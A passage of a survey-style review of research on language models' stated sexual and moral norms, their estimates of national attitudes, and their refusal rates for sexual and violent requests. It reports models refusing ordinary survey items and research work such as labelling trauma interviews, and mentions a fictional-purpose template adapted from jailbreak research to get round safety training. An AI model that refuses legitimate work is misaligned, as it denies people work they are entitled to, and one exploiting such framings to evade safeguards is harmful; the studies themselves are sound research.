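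Not every early model gave tolerant answers. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) tested PaLM, Google's 2022 predecessor to Gemini, on a WVS question about whether respondents would object to homosexual neighbours. Johnson estimated how likely PaLM was to give each answer, then compared this distribution with each country's answers using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. PaLM's answers were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and farthest from those from the Netherlands.

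A model built by an American company therefore won't necessarily express Dutch views on gay neighbours. Google first built PaLM as a base model, without preference training, and later training may explain why chat models answer so differently. But one question about neighbours is weak evidence for that conclusion, especially since PaLM's answers to other WVS questions shifted with small changes in wording.

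### Ten Chinese and ten American models

Nearly all of this early evidence came from American models. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, tested whether models from Chinese companies answer more like Chinese people. They had some reason to expect this, because the Chinese government requires domestic models to embed socialist values.

The researchers chose ten models from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, and ten from American companies, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model answered the 36 statements of the MFQ-2 and the 19 WVS items on whether an act is justifiable. The researchers asked every question in English and Chinese, repeated it 20 times, and averaged the answers. In the main comparison, they assigned the model no nationality and asked what "you think", so the answers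 are stated judgements in the full sense.

The human data came from 517 Chinese and 515 American participants on the MFQ-2, and 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents on the WVS. The study compared every person with every model in two steps.

1. They standardised the ratings. From each rating they subtracted the person's or model's own average, then divided by the spread of that person's or model's ratings. A positive score then means that the person or model rated this item higher than the other items.
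2. They treated each set of standardised scores as a list of numbers, **a** for the person and **b** for the model, and calculated the cosine similarity:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (length of **a** × length of **b**)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and n is 36 for the MFQ-2 or 19 for the WVS. The result is 1 when the two patterns match perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when they are opposite. Because each standardised list averages zero, the result equals the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ratings.

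On the MFQ-2, all twenty models were more similar to the American participants than to the Chinese participants, by 0.175 on average. The gap was larger on the WVS, at about 0.30. A model's country of origin made no detectable difference to the gap on the MFQ-2, and on the WVS the gap was only about 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was a Chinese national, also reduced the gap only slightly.

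The WVS result is based on fewer than twenty models. Claude Opus 4, GPT-4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V2 and ERNIE-4.5 refused certain items, such as whether abortion is justifiable, in all 20 attempts, so Haslett and colleagues left them out of the main WVS comparison. More models answered when the prompt gave them a nationality, and the researchers could then include all but three.

Haslett and colleagues also checked the MFQ-2 gap by comparing the average Chinese ratings with those of individual people. The average was slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese participants. This can happen when people in one group differ more among themselves, because no single pattern then fits them well. Even a model that exactly reproduced the Chinese average would therefore have looked slightly American. But all twenty models skewed substantially more toward Americans than the Chinese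 average did, so this effect explains only part of the gap. On the WVS, the average Chinese ratings were closer to Chinese individuals, as expected.

### The items behind the American likeness

To find out which WVS items produced the skew, Haslett and colleagues removed one item at a time and recalculated every similarity from the other 18. In this analysis the gap was 0.278 with all 19 items, and removing any one of six items narrowed it, so the homosexuality item alone did not make the models look American.

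| Item removed | Gap narrows by | Share of the full gap | Who finds the act more justifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 0.028 | 10% | Americans and models |
| Parents beating children | 0.025 | 9% | Chinese respondents |
| Casual sex | 0.019 | 7% | Americans and models |
| Claiming benefits illicitly | 0.018 | 6% | Chinese respondents |
| Abortion | 0.008 | 3% | Americans and models |
| Divorce | 0.007 | 3% | Americans and models |

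No single item accounts for much of the gap. The shares can't be added up, because each one comes from removing a single item while keeping the rest. Still, homosexuality had the largest effect of the 19 items, and four of the six items concern sex, marriage or abortion.

The models were permissive about consensual sex but, like Americans, rated corporal punishment of children as less justifiable than the Chinese respondents did. One would expect both views from someone who judges acts mainly by whether they injure somebody, as many Western liberals do.

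Chinese companies' models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable, on average, than American companies' models did. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers pass on their own country's sexual norms. Haslett and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that Chinese developers use similar training methods to American developers and similar, largely English text. They cannot confirm this because the companies don't disclose their training data.

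### Are Americans the closest population?

A comparison between two countries can only show which one a model is closer to. A model with thoroughly Swedish views on sex would probably also have been closer to American than to Chinese respondents, even though Pew's 2025 survey found Americans far stricter than Swedes on homosexuality.

Studies that compare models with many countries disagree about which country's answers are closest to the models'. *Which Humans?* found GPT closest to the United States, while Tao and colleagues found their models closest to Nordic and other small, rich countries. They probably differ partly because they used different questions. Homosexuality and abortion make up two of the ten indicators in Tao and colleagues' map, but only a tiny part of the 262 variables in *Which Humans?*. The United States is religious and conservative about sex for a country of its wealth,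 so a survey with more questions on these topics will tend to place a permissive model further from the American average and closer to northern Europe.

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated the map exercise with twelve models and 88 countries, and confirmed the general direction of the earlier result but not the precise location. Ten of the twelve models could be placed, and all ten fell on the self-expression side, including four from China (three versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and 01.AI's Yi-6B). The average position of the ten was only 0.39 units from the average Tao and colleagues found for the GPT models.

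The positions of individual models were much less reliable. Making the prompt friendlier or more combative moved one model by 2.4 units, roughly the distance between some quite different countries. The two smaller Qwen models gave such secular answers that Nguyen and Ahmad had to mark them at the edge of their chart. These measurements make it reasonable to call a model's answers Western, but not to call them specifically Finnish.

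*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compared several models with the latest available round of the European Social Survey, a regular survey of opinion across the continent. The models matched opinion best in Scandinavia and central Europe and worst in some Balkan and Baltic countries. Sweden had the best match and Bulgaria the worst, and the gap between them was larger than the gap between groups defined by any single social or demographic characteristic. The survey covers far more than sexual morality. It also has no American respondents, so it can't show whether the models are closer to Swedes or to Americans.

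Based on these studies, models' answers about homosexuality are probably closer to those of people in north-western Europe than to those of people in the United States. There is much less evidence about casual sex, pornography or affairs, because Tao and colleagues did not ask about any of these and Haslett and colleagues compared only two countries.

### Are models more permissive than every country?

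The method of Haslett and colleagues cannot answer this question, because it standardises the ratings, which removes their overall level. Suppose one respondent rates homosexuality 9, casual sex 7 and terrorism 5, and another rates them 5, 3 and 1. The first is four points more permissive on every act, but both rate homosexuality two points above their own average and terrorism two points below it, so their similarity is 1, the highest possible score. A model could therefore match the American pattern of answers while being far more or far less permissive than Americans.

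Raw scores on homosexuality are available for a few models. Nguyen and Ahmad report that GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B and Microsoft's Phi3-Mini rated its justifiability at 10, the top of the scale, every time. These four models are therefore more permissive on this item than every national average, because a country can average 10 only if every respondent answers 10, and even in Sweden a small minority disapproves of homosexuality.

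The models score above every national average, but they are not necessarily more permissive than every group of people. Plenty of people everywhere answer 10, and it may well be the most common answer in the most tolerant countries, but no country's population chooses it unanimously. The models match the most accepting part of the public and leave out the rest, including the minority who disapprove and those who answer 6 or 7.

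Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest model in Nguyen and Ahmad's study, had no fixed answer on homosexuality. They reworded the prompt in 29 ways, and 25 of the rewordings produced a different number from the original. The answers had a standard deviation of 1.23 on the ten-point scale. Sonnet 4.6 was also much less extreme than GPT-4o on the map's self-expression axis, at 1.28 compared with 3.66.

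In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, a related Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, and a large model from the French company Mistral both tended to choose the midpoint of the scale. Their answers are hard to interpret because a rating of 5 for homosexuality could reflect either neutrality or partial disapproval. That rating would be more conservative than northern European averages and more liberal than Nigeria's, so a researcher might conclude that the model had the morals of some country in between. If developers are training newer models to avoid taking sides, the models' measured sexual norms will drift towards the middle of the scale without any change in what text about sex they treat as acceptable.

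Refusals cause a similar problem. Meta's Llama3.1-8B refused to rate homosexuality and abortion under all 30 versions of the prompt, though it answered the other eight questions, so Nguyen and Ahmad could not place it on the map. In their data and in Haslett and colleagues', the models that refuse most consistently do so on contested moral questions. The published scores on sexual morality therefore come from the models that answered, which may be the more permissive ones.

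Whether a model answers depends partly on the prompt. When Haslett and colleagues asked GPT-4o for its own view, it refused at least one WVS item every time, but when Nguyen and Ahmad told it that it was a human being, it gave a number for homosexuality. Assigning a role may therefore help researchers get a complete set of answers, but those answers are then not clearly the model's own.

Some indirect evidence also suggests that models are generally permissive. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) found that models rate most topics as more acceptable than WVS and Pew respondents do, although that study was about how well models capture the views of different countries. Researchers have yet to compare models' raw scores on casual sex, prostitution and sex before marriage with every national average. This would need no new fieldwork, because the WVS already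 publishes the human answers.

### Purity scores

Moral foundations theory measures purity more directly than questions about homosexuality or casual sex do, and several researchers have applied it to models.

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave 21 models from six companies 116 one-sentence scenes, most of which show someone violating a single moral foundation. Purity is called sanctity here, and one of its scenes reads: "You see a man having sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it." Other scenes show people who merely defy convention, such as someone who refuses to replace an old rotary phone. The models rated each act from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). Kirgis compared their ratings with those of a nationally representative American sample that Scott Clifford and colleagues surveyed for a 2015 paper.

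For each foundation and company, Kirgis calculated the average difference between the models' ratings and the human ones:

difference = average over scenes of (model's rating − average human rating)

On the whole, the models were more lenient than Americans (negative differences) on sanctity, authority and loyalty, with loyalty furthest from the human ratings. They were stricter (positive differences) on care, fairness and liberty. Americans on the political left also give relatively more weight to care and fairness, while those on the right weigh the foundations more equally. This suggests that the models resemble American liberals more than the average American, which fits the evidence that the models' views on homosexuality are closer to Sweden's than to America's.

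Nearly every company's larger, more capable models were further from the American sample than its smaller ones. The larger models differed mainly in showing less concern for loyalty and authority and more for care, fairness and liberty. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to the human ratings than recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Companies also differed on sanctity. The second most important difference among the models was a trade-off between sanctity on one side and fairness and liberty on the other.

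In Kirgis's study, models that judged violations of care harshly also tended to judge violations of sanctity harshly. Kirgis suspects that companies train models so hard against toxic output that the models rate anything unpleasant badly. If so, a model may condemn the man with the chicken out of the same general caution that makes it condemn bullying, and a high sanctity score would be weak evidence that the model holds purity norms. The study is also limited because it used ten answers per scene for most models and a single human sample that was about a decade old.

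The people in Kirgis's comparison were all American, so it shows that models rate purity lower than Americans do, but not how models compare with other populations. According to Haslett and colleagues, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2025), by Alia Zewail and colleagues, found that GPT models answer the MFQ-2 more like people in Western countries than like people elsewhere, including in their low purity ratings. This agrees with the human data, in which less WEIRD populations, such as Egypt's, endorse purity more strongly.

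### Why do Western languages raise purity scores?

Models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral gave higher purity ratings in languages such as English and French than in languages such as Chinese and Japanese, according to Haslett and colleagues' summary of Meltem Aksoy's *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024). If low purity is a Western trait, one might expect Western languages to produce lower ratings.

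The two findings can both be true, because Zewail and colleagues compared models with people, while Aksoy compared the same models' answers across languages. In an invented example, a model averages 2.4 on purity in English and 2.1 in Chinese, while people in most countries average above 3. Its score differs by language but is low in both. Aksoy's result does undermine the idea that asking a question in Chinese brings out Chinese norms.

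Aksoy's result might reflect a change in how strongly the models agree with moral statements in general, since care and loyalty scored higher in Western languages as well as purity. If a model agrees more strongly with moral statements in English, all three scores will rise without purity becoming more important relative to the others. Haslett and colleagues' standardised scores remove this kind of shift. On these scores, models moved slightly towards Chinese participants when the questionnaire was in Chinese, as one would expect. Haslett and colleagues favour a simpler explanation, that models reason less well about morality in languages for which they have less training text.

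In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) note that when a researcher translates a question into Chinese, the model usually also reasons in Chinese, so either change could affect the answer. They separated the two by giving models everyday moral dilemmas in English or Chinese and instructing them to reason in one language or the other. In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. One model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese.

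Across the nine models that completed every combination, changing the language of the reasoning shifted the verdicts by 7.2 percentage points on average, and changing the language of the dilemma shifted them by 3.5. Most models were also more lenient in Chinese than in English, which is compatible with all moral judgements, including those about purity, becoming milder in Chinese. But the dilemmas mainly concerned family and institutional conflicts, so they are only indirect evidence about purity, and the results may differ in Aksoy's other languages.

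### Care mattered more than purity

Haslett and colleagues also ran their removal test on the MFQ-2, taking out all six statements for one foundation at a time. Only removing care brought the models relatively closer to the Chinese participants, narrowing the gap by 0.056, about a third of the total. The Americans and the models both rated the care statements higher than those of any other foundation, whereas the Chinese participants gave them only average ratings. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests on models, likewise describes the typical model as avoiding harm and tending to put fairness first.

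Removing purity had no such effect. This doesn't conflict with Zewail and colleagues' finding, because China may be a poor comparison for detecting a skew on purity. The test can detect a skew on a foundation only if Chinese and American participants rank that foundation differently among their own concerns. Egypt or Saudi Arabia would provide a stronger contrast.

The models' answers about sexual morality helped make them look American on the WVS, but their answers about purity did not do so on the MFQ-2. The WVS items cover homosexuality, casual sex and abortion. The MFQ-2's purity statements mention none of these, and half of them have nothing to do with sex.

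## Can models report the sexual norms of other populations?

A model that rates homosexuality 10 out of 10 when asked for its own view may still report correctly that most Nigerians condemn it. Such a report is an attributed judgement, and researchers can check it against surveys. The best recent models' estimates for a country are usually fairly close to its people's survey answers. But their accuracy varies a lot between countries, and they understate both how much attitudes change and how much people within a country differ.

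### From prompt to error

In the basic test, a researcher asks a model how people in a named country judge an act and turns the reply into a number. The researcher repeats this for many countries and acts, then usually measures accuracy as the correlation between the model's numbers and the average answers in the WVS or a Pew survey.

The example below illustrates the steps using Singaporeans' views on homosexuality. The prompt follows the wording that Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) used for 40 countries in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, but the model's reply is invented.

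1. The prompt begins "Consider adults living in Singapore in 2020" and gives the WVS question on homosexuality with its ten-point scale. It asks for the probability that a member of this population chooses each number.
2. Suppose the model assigns 30 per cent to 1, 20 per cent to 3, 40 per cent to 5 and 10 per cent to 8. The average it predicts is (0.3 × 1) + (0.2 × 3) + (0.4 × 5) + (0.1 × 8) = 3.7.
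3. The real average in Singapore was about 3.4, so the model overestimates acceptance by 0.3 points.
4. Many studies convert ratings to a scale from −1 to 1 by subtracting 5.5 and dividing by 4.5. On that scale the error is about 0.07.

The invented reply's average is only slightly wrong, but the reply also understates how much Singaporeans' answers vary. Its standard deviation is 2.2, compared with about 3.0 for the real answers, because the model put most Singaporeans between 3 and 5. A correlation between averages cannot detect this error in the spread.

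### Early models made countries look alike

Ramezani and Xu ran an early version of the test on models that could not reliably answer questions. They gave GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, statements such as "In [Country] getting a divorce is always justifiable" and compared the probability of that ending with the probability of "never justifiable". They repeated this with five pairs of endings and averaged the results:

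score = average of log(probability of approving ending ÷ probability of condemning ending)

A positive score means the model assigns a higher probability to approving continuations than to disapproving ones. GPT-3's scores correlated at 0.41 with the WVS averages and 0.50 with Pew's. When Ramezani and Xu used multiple-choice questions instead, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.66.

GPT-3 was more accurate for rich Western countries than for others, and its mistakes about sex understated the difference between the West and the rest of the world. Relative to its other scores, it underestimated acceptance of homosexuality, divorce and sex before marriage in rich Western countries, and overestimated acceptance of casual sex and abortion elsewhere.

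*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* measured this shrinkage in five small models, each with fewer than a billion parameters. On the scale from −1 to 1, the variance of country averages for homosexuality was 0.209 in the WVS, but between 0.002 and 0.018 in the models. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the models' scores came from probabilities and people's from ratings. But two of the models also ranked homosexuality among the topics on which countries agree most, and the difference in scoring can't explain that error. When asked whether two countries judged an act similarly, the models were right about half the time, which is what guessing would achieve.

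Further training can reduce the problem. Ramezani and Xu trained GPT-2, a smaller predecessor of GPT-3, on individual WVS answers. For countries left out of the training data, its correlation with the survey rose from 0.23 to 0.76. But its correlation with English speakers' ratings of everyday moral rules fell from 0.80 to 0.72.

### Larger models and higher correlations

Larger models gave mixed results at first. Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues tested about twenty models in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025). GPT-4o's correlation was 0.50 with the WVS and 0.62 with Pew, while Llama-2-70B's correlations were negative, at −0.33 and −0.60. The researchers asked GPT-4o for a rating but scored Llama-2-70B by the probability method, so part of the gap may come from the difference in method.

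Later that year, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) reported much higher figures for twenty models in *EvalMORAAL*. They prompted each model to recall a country's main norms about an act, reason about whether the act is acceptable in that culture, and then give a score. They averaged the scores from five replies. Claude 3 Opus reached a correlation of 0.90 with the WVS, and GPT-4o reached 0.89.

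GPT-4o's score rose from 0.50 to 0.89 when researchers asked it differently, which suggests that a low score can reflect a poor prompt as much as missing knowledge. Llama-3.3-70B's rise from 0.04 in the earlier study to 0.66 in the later one is harder to explain, because both figures came from the probability method with similar wording. The exact correlations in these studies therefore deserve some caution.

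The correlations also exaggerate how well models report the norms of particular countries. *EvalMORAAL* pools every combination of country and act (1,045 for the WVS). A model that gave the same ratings for every country, with terrorism low and divorce higher, could still get a positive correlation, because people in nearly every country rank those two acts that way. A stricter test would correlate the model's ratings of one act, such as homosexuality, with the survey's ratings across countries.

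The errors on homosexuality provide a partial substitute. On the scale from −1 to 1, the average error was 0.31 for the most accurate group of models and 0.47 for the least accurate, or about 1.4 and 2.1 points on the ten-point scale. A model that gave every country the same worldwide average would have an error of at most about 0.46, the standard deviation of the real country averages. The least accurate group therefore did no better than a model that ignored the country. The most accurate group did better, but an error of 1.4 points is still large. Its errors were smaller on sex before marriage (0.26) and casual sex (0.22).

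Some of the errors for other topics are hard to believe. The largest were on political violence, terrorism and wife-beating, which almost everyone condemns. The models condemned terrorism too, with an average score of −0.91, which is hard to reconcile with the reported errors of 0.37 to 0.59. The survey averages are also flawed, because the researchers counted missing answers as 0, the midpoint. If a fifth of a country's respondents decline to answer about homosexuality and the rest average −0.9, the country's score becomes −0.72, and a model that scored −0.9 would appear too harsh.

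*EvalMORAAL* also found a regional gap, with an average correlation of 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the rest. The most likely reason is that models are trained on less text from and about non-Western regions. The gap may also depend on who wrote that text. Ramezani and Xu point out that an English sentence about another country's morals may come from someone who lives there or from an American describing it from outside. A model trained mostly on American descriptions of Nigeria, for example, would learn what Americans believe about Nigerians.

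### Newer models and changing attitudes

Daryani and colleagues tested four newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. They placed the models' replies and the WVS data on their own version of the Inglehart–Welzel map, where the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre. When the prompt named no country, the models' positions were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's latest survey position. Naming the country reduced this distance to between 0.15 and 0.24 units.

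Most of the earlier compression had gone. Across four models and two axes, only three of the eight comparisons showed clear compression. Claude showed the most, spreading countries along the traditional–secular axis only 65 per cent as widely as the survey did. The models placed Iran most accurately, and four of the five countries they placed worst were Thailand, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, so accuracy did not simply follow a country's wealth or the amount of text in its language.

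On homosexuality, the models' average estimate was 4.32 out of 10, compared with 3.58 among WVS respondents. On abortion, it was 4.14, compared with 3.23. The model and survey averages weight countries differently, so the gaps are approximate, but both suggest that models overestimate acceptance. The study left out the homosexuality item for Egypt, Iraq, Morocco, Peru and Turkey because at least one survey in each country had too few answers. These include several of the countries where overestimating acceptance would matter most.

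The same study tested whether models can report how a country has changed. The researchers named the year of each survey, from about 1999 to 2023, and compared the model's movement across the map with the country's real movement. In the ten countries that moved steadily in one direction, the typical model reproduced between 45 and 68 per cent of the change. Six other countries reversed direction, and the four models reproduced the reversal in four of the 24 combinations of country and model.

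When a prompt named no year, the models' answers most resembled surveys taken, on average, 4.5 to 7 years before the latest one. Random error could produce some of this lag, because the latest survey is the newest possible match and an error can only make a model look out of date. The shortfall in movement is therefore better evidence.

Daryani and colleagues measured change over the whole map, so we don't know how well models track attitudes to homosexuality. If the same shortfall applies to these attitudes, the errors will be largest where opinion has changed fastest, as it has in South Korea and South Africa.

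### Personas and the spread within a country

Researchers can also obtain attributed judgements through persona prompting, where they describe a person, sometimes only by nationality, and tell the model to answer as that person would. Haslett and colleagues found that telling models they were Chinese moved their answers only slightly towards those of Chinese respondents. This seems to conflict with the large effect that Daryani and colleagues found from naming a country. Newer models may partly explain the difference, but the tasks also differed. Estimating how a population answers may be easier for a model than answering as one of its members.

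Longer descriptions do not always help. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, gave two small models personas based on eight traits of real American WVS respondents, including age, education, income, religion and ethnicity. The personas did not clearly improve the overall match with the respondents' answers and often made it worse, mainly on a few questions and for groups with few respondents. Two people of the same age, religion and income can disagree completely about sex, so these traits give a model little information about a person's views and may lead it to rely on stereotypes.

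In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) built personas from people's values. They turned each of a WVS respondent's answers to the ten map indicators into a sentence beginning "You", then had the model answer other survey questions as that person. They repeated this for a sample of respondents from each country and averaged the results. In ten countries, including Ghana, Jordan, Japan and Sweden, these personas usually predicted national averages better than a country name or a list of demographic traits did. The gains were largest for countries that models otherwise predict badly, such as Ghana.

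Personas worked better when a sentence about opposing homosexuality also discouraged the model from treating the person as conservative in general. Without that wording, the models generalized too much from one sexual attitude. The earlier survey evidence shows that people who hold one conservative attitude may not hold others. In Turkey, for example, most people condemn homosexuality but few condemn divorce.

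Even with good personas, the simulated answers varied less than real people's. A common remedy is to raise the model's temperature, a setting that evens out the probabilities of the possible answers. But this also pulls the average towards the middle of the scale. In a country where nearly everyone answers 1 on homosexuality, it would invent tolerance that isn't there. Abels and colleagues added a correction:

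new probability of answer r ∝ (old probability)^(1/T) × e^(βr)

T is the temperature, and values above 1 spread the answers out. The researchers set T using the other survey questions, and the resulting spread was much closer to the human one. They chose β to keep the average unchanged, so this calibration cannot correct an error in the average. In the Singapore example, it could raise the standard deviation from 2.2 towards 3.0, but the predicted average would still be 3.7.

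The study provides little direct evidence about sexual norms. The researchers built the personas partly from answers about homosexuality and abortion, so they could not also use those topics as test questions. The only related test question was about divorce.

Personas also need to occur in the right proportions. Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, generated one persona for each of 93,312 combinations of values, and the personas' answers broadly tracked those of human groups defined by continent, education and type of residence. But unlike a real population, this set gives rare outlooks the same weight as common ones. The model also had to choose a plausible country for each persona, and it chose the United States most often.

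### Knowledge without endorsement

GPT-4o rated homosexuality 10 every time Nguyen and Ahmad asked, yet its estimates of other countries' moral views were among the most accurate in *EvalMORAAL*. A model can therefore report Nigerian opinion accurately without sharing it, so a permissive answer of its own doesn't show that it is ignorant of that opinion.

A model can use information about a population's norms without adopting them. If a gay man in Lagos asks how to tell his parents about his partner, the model needs an accurate estimate of how widely Nigerians condemn homosexuality, because that affects the risks he faces. A model that overestimates acceptance may give him dangerous advice. But public opinion is no guide to his own values, and a model that condemned him to fit "Nigerian norms" would be treating a national average as a fact about him. The average is an even weaker guide to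 any one person's views in countries where opinion is more divided, such as Singapore.

The same limits apply when researchers use models in place of survey respondents or developers use them in place of human safety raters. Value personas can help estimate answers to questions that a survey left out, but building them requires real answers from people in the country being studied. If a survey could not ask about homosexuality at all, a model will still produce a number, but there will be no human answers to check it against.

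## What do models do when users ask for sexual or violent content?

A model's stated views on sex and its estimates of other people's views don't determine what it will write. Models often decline or tone down sexual requests, and people often complain that they restrict sex more than violence. The evidence for this complaint is weaker than it looks, because the largest tests compare erotic writing with help in committing violent crimes. Models from different companies also respond so differently to the same sexual request that national norms can't explain much of their behavior.

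### GPT-4o in 2024

In *Examining Multimodal Gender and Content Bias in ChatGPT-4o*, Balestri (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with short requests about sexual acts, killing, bomb-making and illegal drugs. Balestri put each request into the same template, which said the output was for hypothetical and fictional purposes, and submitted it 30 times, each time in a new session. GPT-4o answered about 37 per cent of the sexual requests and 68 per cent of the violent or drug-related ones.

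The average for the violent requests includes requests about making or injecting drugs, nearly all of which GPT-4o answered. Without these, the average falls to about 57 per cent. Several of the sexual requests also used crude slang, while the violent ones used plain words such as "kill", so GPT-4o may have been refusing vulgar language as much as sex.

Balestri did not match the requests for severity, and it is hard to say what would count as a match. GPT-4o answered the violent and drug-related requests more often than the sexual ones, even though they could lead to far more harm. But several of the sexual requests called for graphic detail, which a reply about killing does not need. Balestri also adapted the prompt template from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The results may therefore show which restrictions were easiest to get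 round, rather than which ones ordinary users encounter.

GPT-4o was much stricter when a request mentioned women. It answered 7 per cent of the sexual or violent requests about women or female bodies, compared with 56 per cent of the equivalent requests about men. It answered 80 per cent of the requests about killing a man, but none about killing a woman or a white, Black, Asian or Native American person. Because the pattern extended beyond sex, a rule against targeting particular groups fits these refusals better than a purity norm such as female modesty. Balestri suspects that companies were mainly afraid of lawsuits and bad publicity, especially over fake pornography of real women.

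In a second test, Balestri asked GPT-4o to add things to a picture of a nuclear disaster. The model added corpses and blood within four attempts, but in ten attempts it never added a naked person, or even a half-naked man. Crude wording can't explain this result, though the test used only one picture.

### When violence means real crime

The order reverses in a newer study, *You Shouldn't Have Asked*. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and counted how often each model failed to deliver what the prompt asked for. They sorted the prompts into the 14 hazard categories of Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each of eight models declined in three of these categories.

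| Model | Violent crimes | Sex-related crimes | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 83 | 76 |
| GPT-5.3 | 100 | 94 | 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 94 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 100 | 88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92 | 81 | 50 |
| Grok 4.20 | 92 | 93 | 68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 94 | 84 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85 | 83 | 48 |

Across all 16 models, the average was 95 per cent for violent crimes and about 71 per cent for sexual content.

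Both studies tested GPT-4o. It declined every violent-crime prompt from Li and colleagues, but answered Balestri's plainest request about killing, which named no victim, in 90 per cent of trials. The fictional template is the most likely reason for the difference, although OpenAI may also have updated the model between the studies. The two studies therefore don't show that models have become stricter about violence and more relaxed about sex since 2024.

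The two categories also cover different kinds of request. One of the violent prompts asks where to stab someone to paralyse them. Refusing it can prevent an injury, which is not usually true of refusing an erotic story. Llama Guard's hazard list has a category for sexual content but none for graphic violence in fiction, so a novelist's sex scene can count as a hazard while an equally graphic torture scene fits no category. A fair test would ask the same models for both scenes, which none of these studies did.

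Models also refuse requests involving violence that nobody intends to commit. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) used models to label themes in interviews with survivors of firearm violence. The models refused 44 per cent of the requests on average, most often because of the survivors' descriptions of the violence. They also often refused passages about sexual activity, although sexual behaviour was a main subject of the original interviews.

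Li and colleagues found that refusal rates for sexual content changed little between model generations. The rate rose from 76 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 84 per cent for GPT-5.3, and fell from 80 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 72 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. They used only 25 prompts in this category, so each change amounts to about two prompts. The newest models they tested date from early 2026, and later ones may behave differently.

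The way models refuse has changed much more. Across all 14 categories, the share of refusals that gave a moral reason rose from 8 per cent for GPT-4o to 87 per cent for GPT-5.3, while the share that included an apology fell from 94 per cent to 4 per cent. The rise in moral reasons doesn't show a purity norm, because the researchers counted harm and illegality as moral reasons, as well as impropriety.

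### Fifteen models in 13 languages

For *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues wrote 1,118 provocative questions and statements about politics, religion, sexuality, hate speech and other unsafe subjects. They translated these into 13 languages and sent a selection to 15 models, using connections in 12 countries for the models that run online. They collected more than 700,000 replies. They presented the work at a security conference in February 2026, but the models date from 2025 or earlier.

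Lipphardt and colleagues distinguished hard moderation (outright refusal) from soft moderation (evasive, partial or moralising replies). Sexuality drew the most hard moderation, at 22 per cent of replies, compared with 9 per cent for hate speech. Soft moderation was more common for hate speech (53 per cent) than for sexuality (41 per cent). They state in one passage that sexuality drew the most soft moderation, but this is inconsistent with their own figures.

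Many replies fit both categories. If these replies are counted only as refusals, outright refusals make up about half of all moderation of sexual material but only a sixth of the moderation of hate speech. Models tended to argue with hateful statements and refuse sexual ones.

Soft moderation doesn't always indicate prudishness. When a user wrote that gay people were a burden on society, Gemini 2.0 Flash strongly disagreed, and the researchers counted its reply as soft moderation. In a survey of attitudes, the same reply would count as tolerant. The user's statement came from the hate-speech set, but if the sexuality set contains similar statements, part of that set's 41 per cent reflects acceptance of gay people.

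Moderation rates differed most on the German set of sexuality statements. Claude 3.5 Haiku moderated 54.4 per cent of its replies and GPT-4.1 only 6.9 per cent. Both models come from American companies and received the same statements, so neither the developer's country nor the choice of statements explains the gap. But the German set contains only five statements, which the researchers repeated across languages and locations, so two or three of them could account for the whole difference.

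Comparisons between national sets are weaker still. The researchers chose statements that were controversial in each country, partly on the advice of its citizens. The Cuban set, for example, includes a question about where to find prostitutes. If models moderate one country's set more than another's, the reason may be that its statements are more provocative. Each country has only five to ten sexuality statements of its own, and another 48 are shared between countries.

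Comparing languages is fairer, because the models received translations of the same statements. Across all subjects, they moderated 34 per cent of replies in Zulu, 28 per cent in German and 22 per cent in Portuguese. Lipphardt and colleagues suspect that models are more cautious in Zulu because they were trained on too little Zulu text. German had the highest rate of outright refusal, at 13 per cent. Pew found Germans unusually relaxed about homosexuality and pornography, so this result doesn't suggest that models adopt a population's sexual norms along with its language. But the language figures are only indirect evidence about sex, because they cover every subject.

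The effect of location is also hard to isolate. Replies collected through Russia had the highest overall moderation rate, 33 per cent, compared with an average of 30. But OpenAI's and Google's models were unavailable there, and GPT-4.1 had the lowest moderation rate in the study. The Russian figure may be high because it leaves out some of the more permissive models.

### Four responses to romantic role-play

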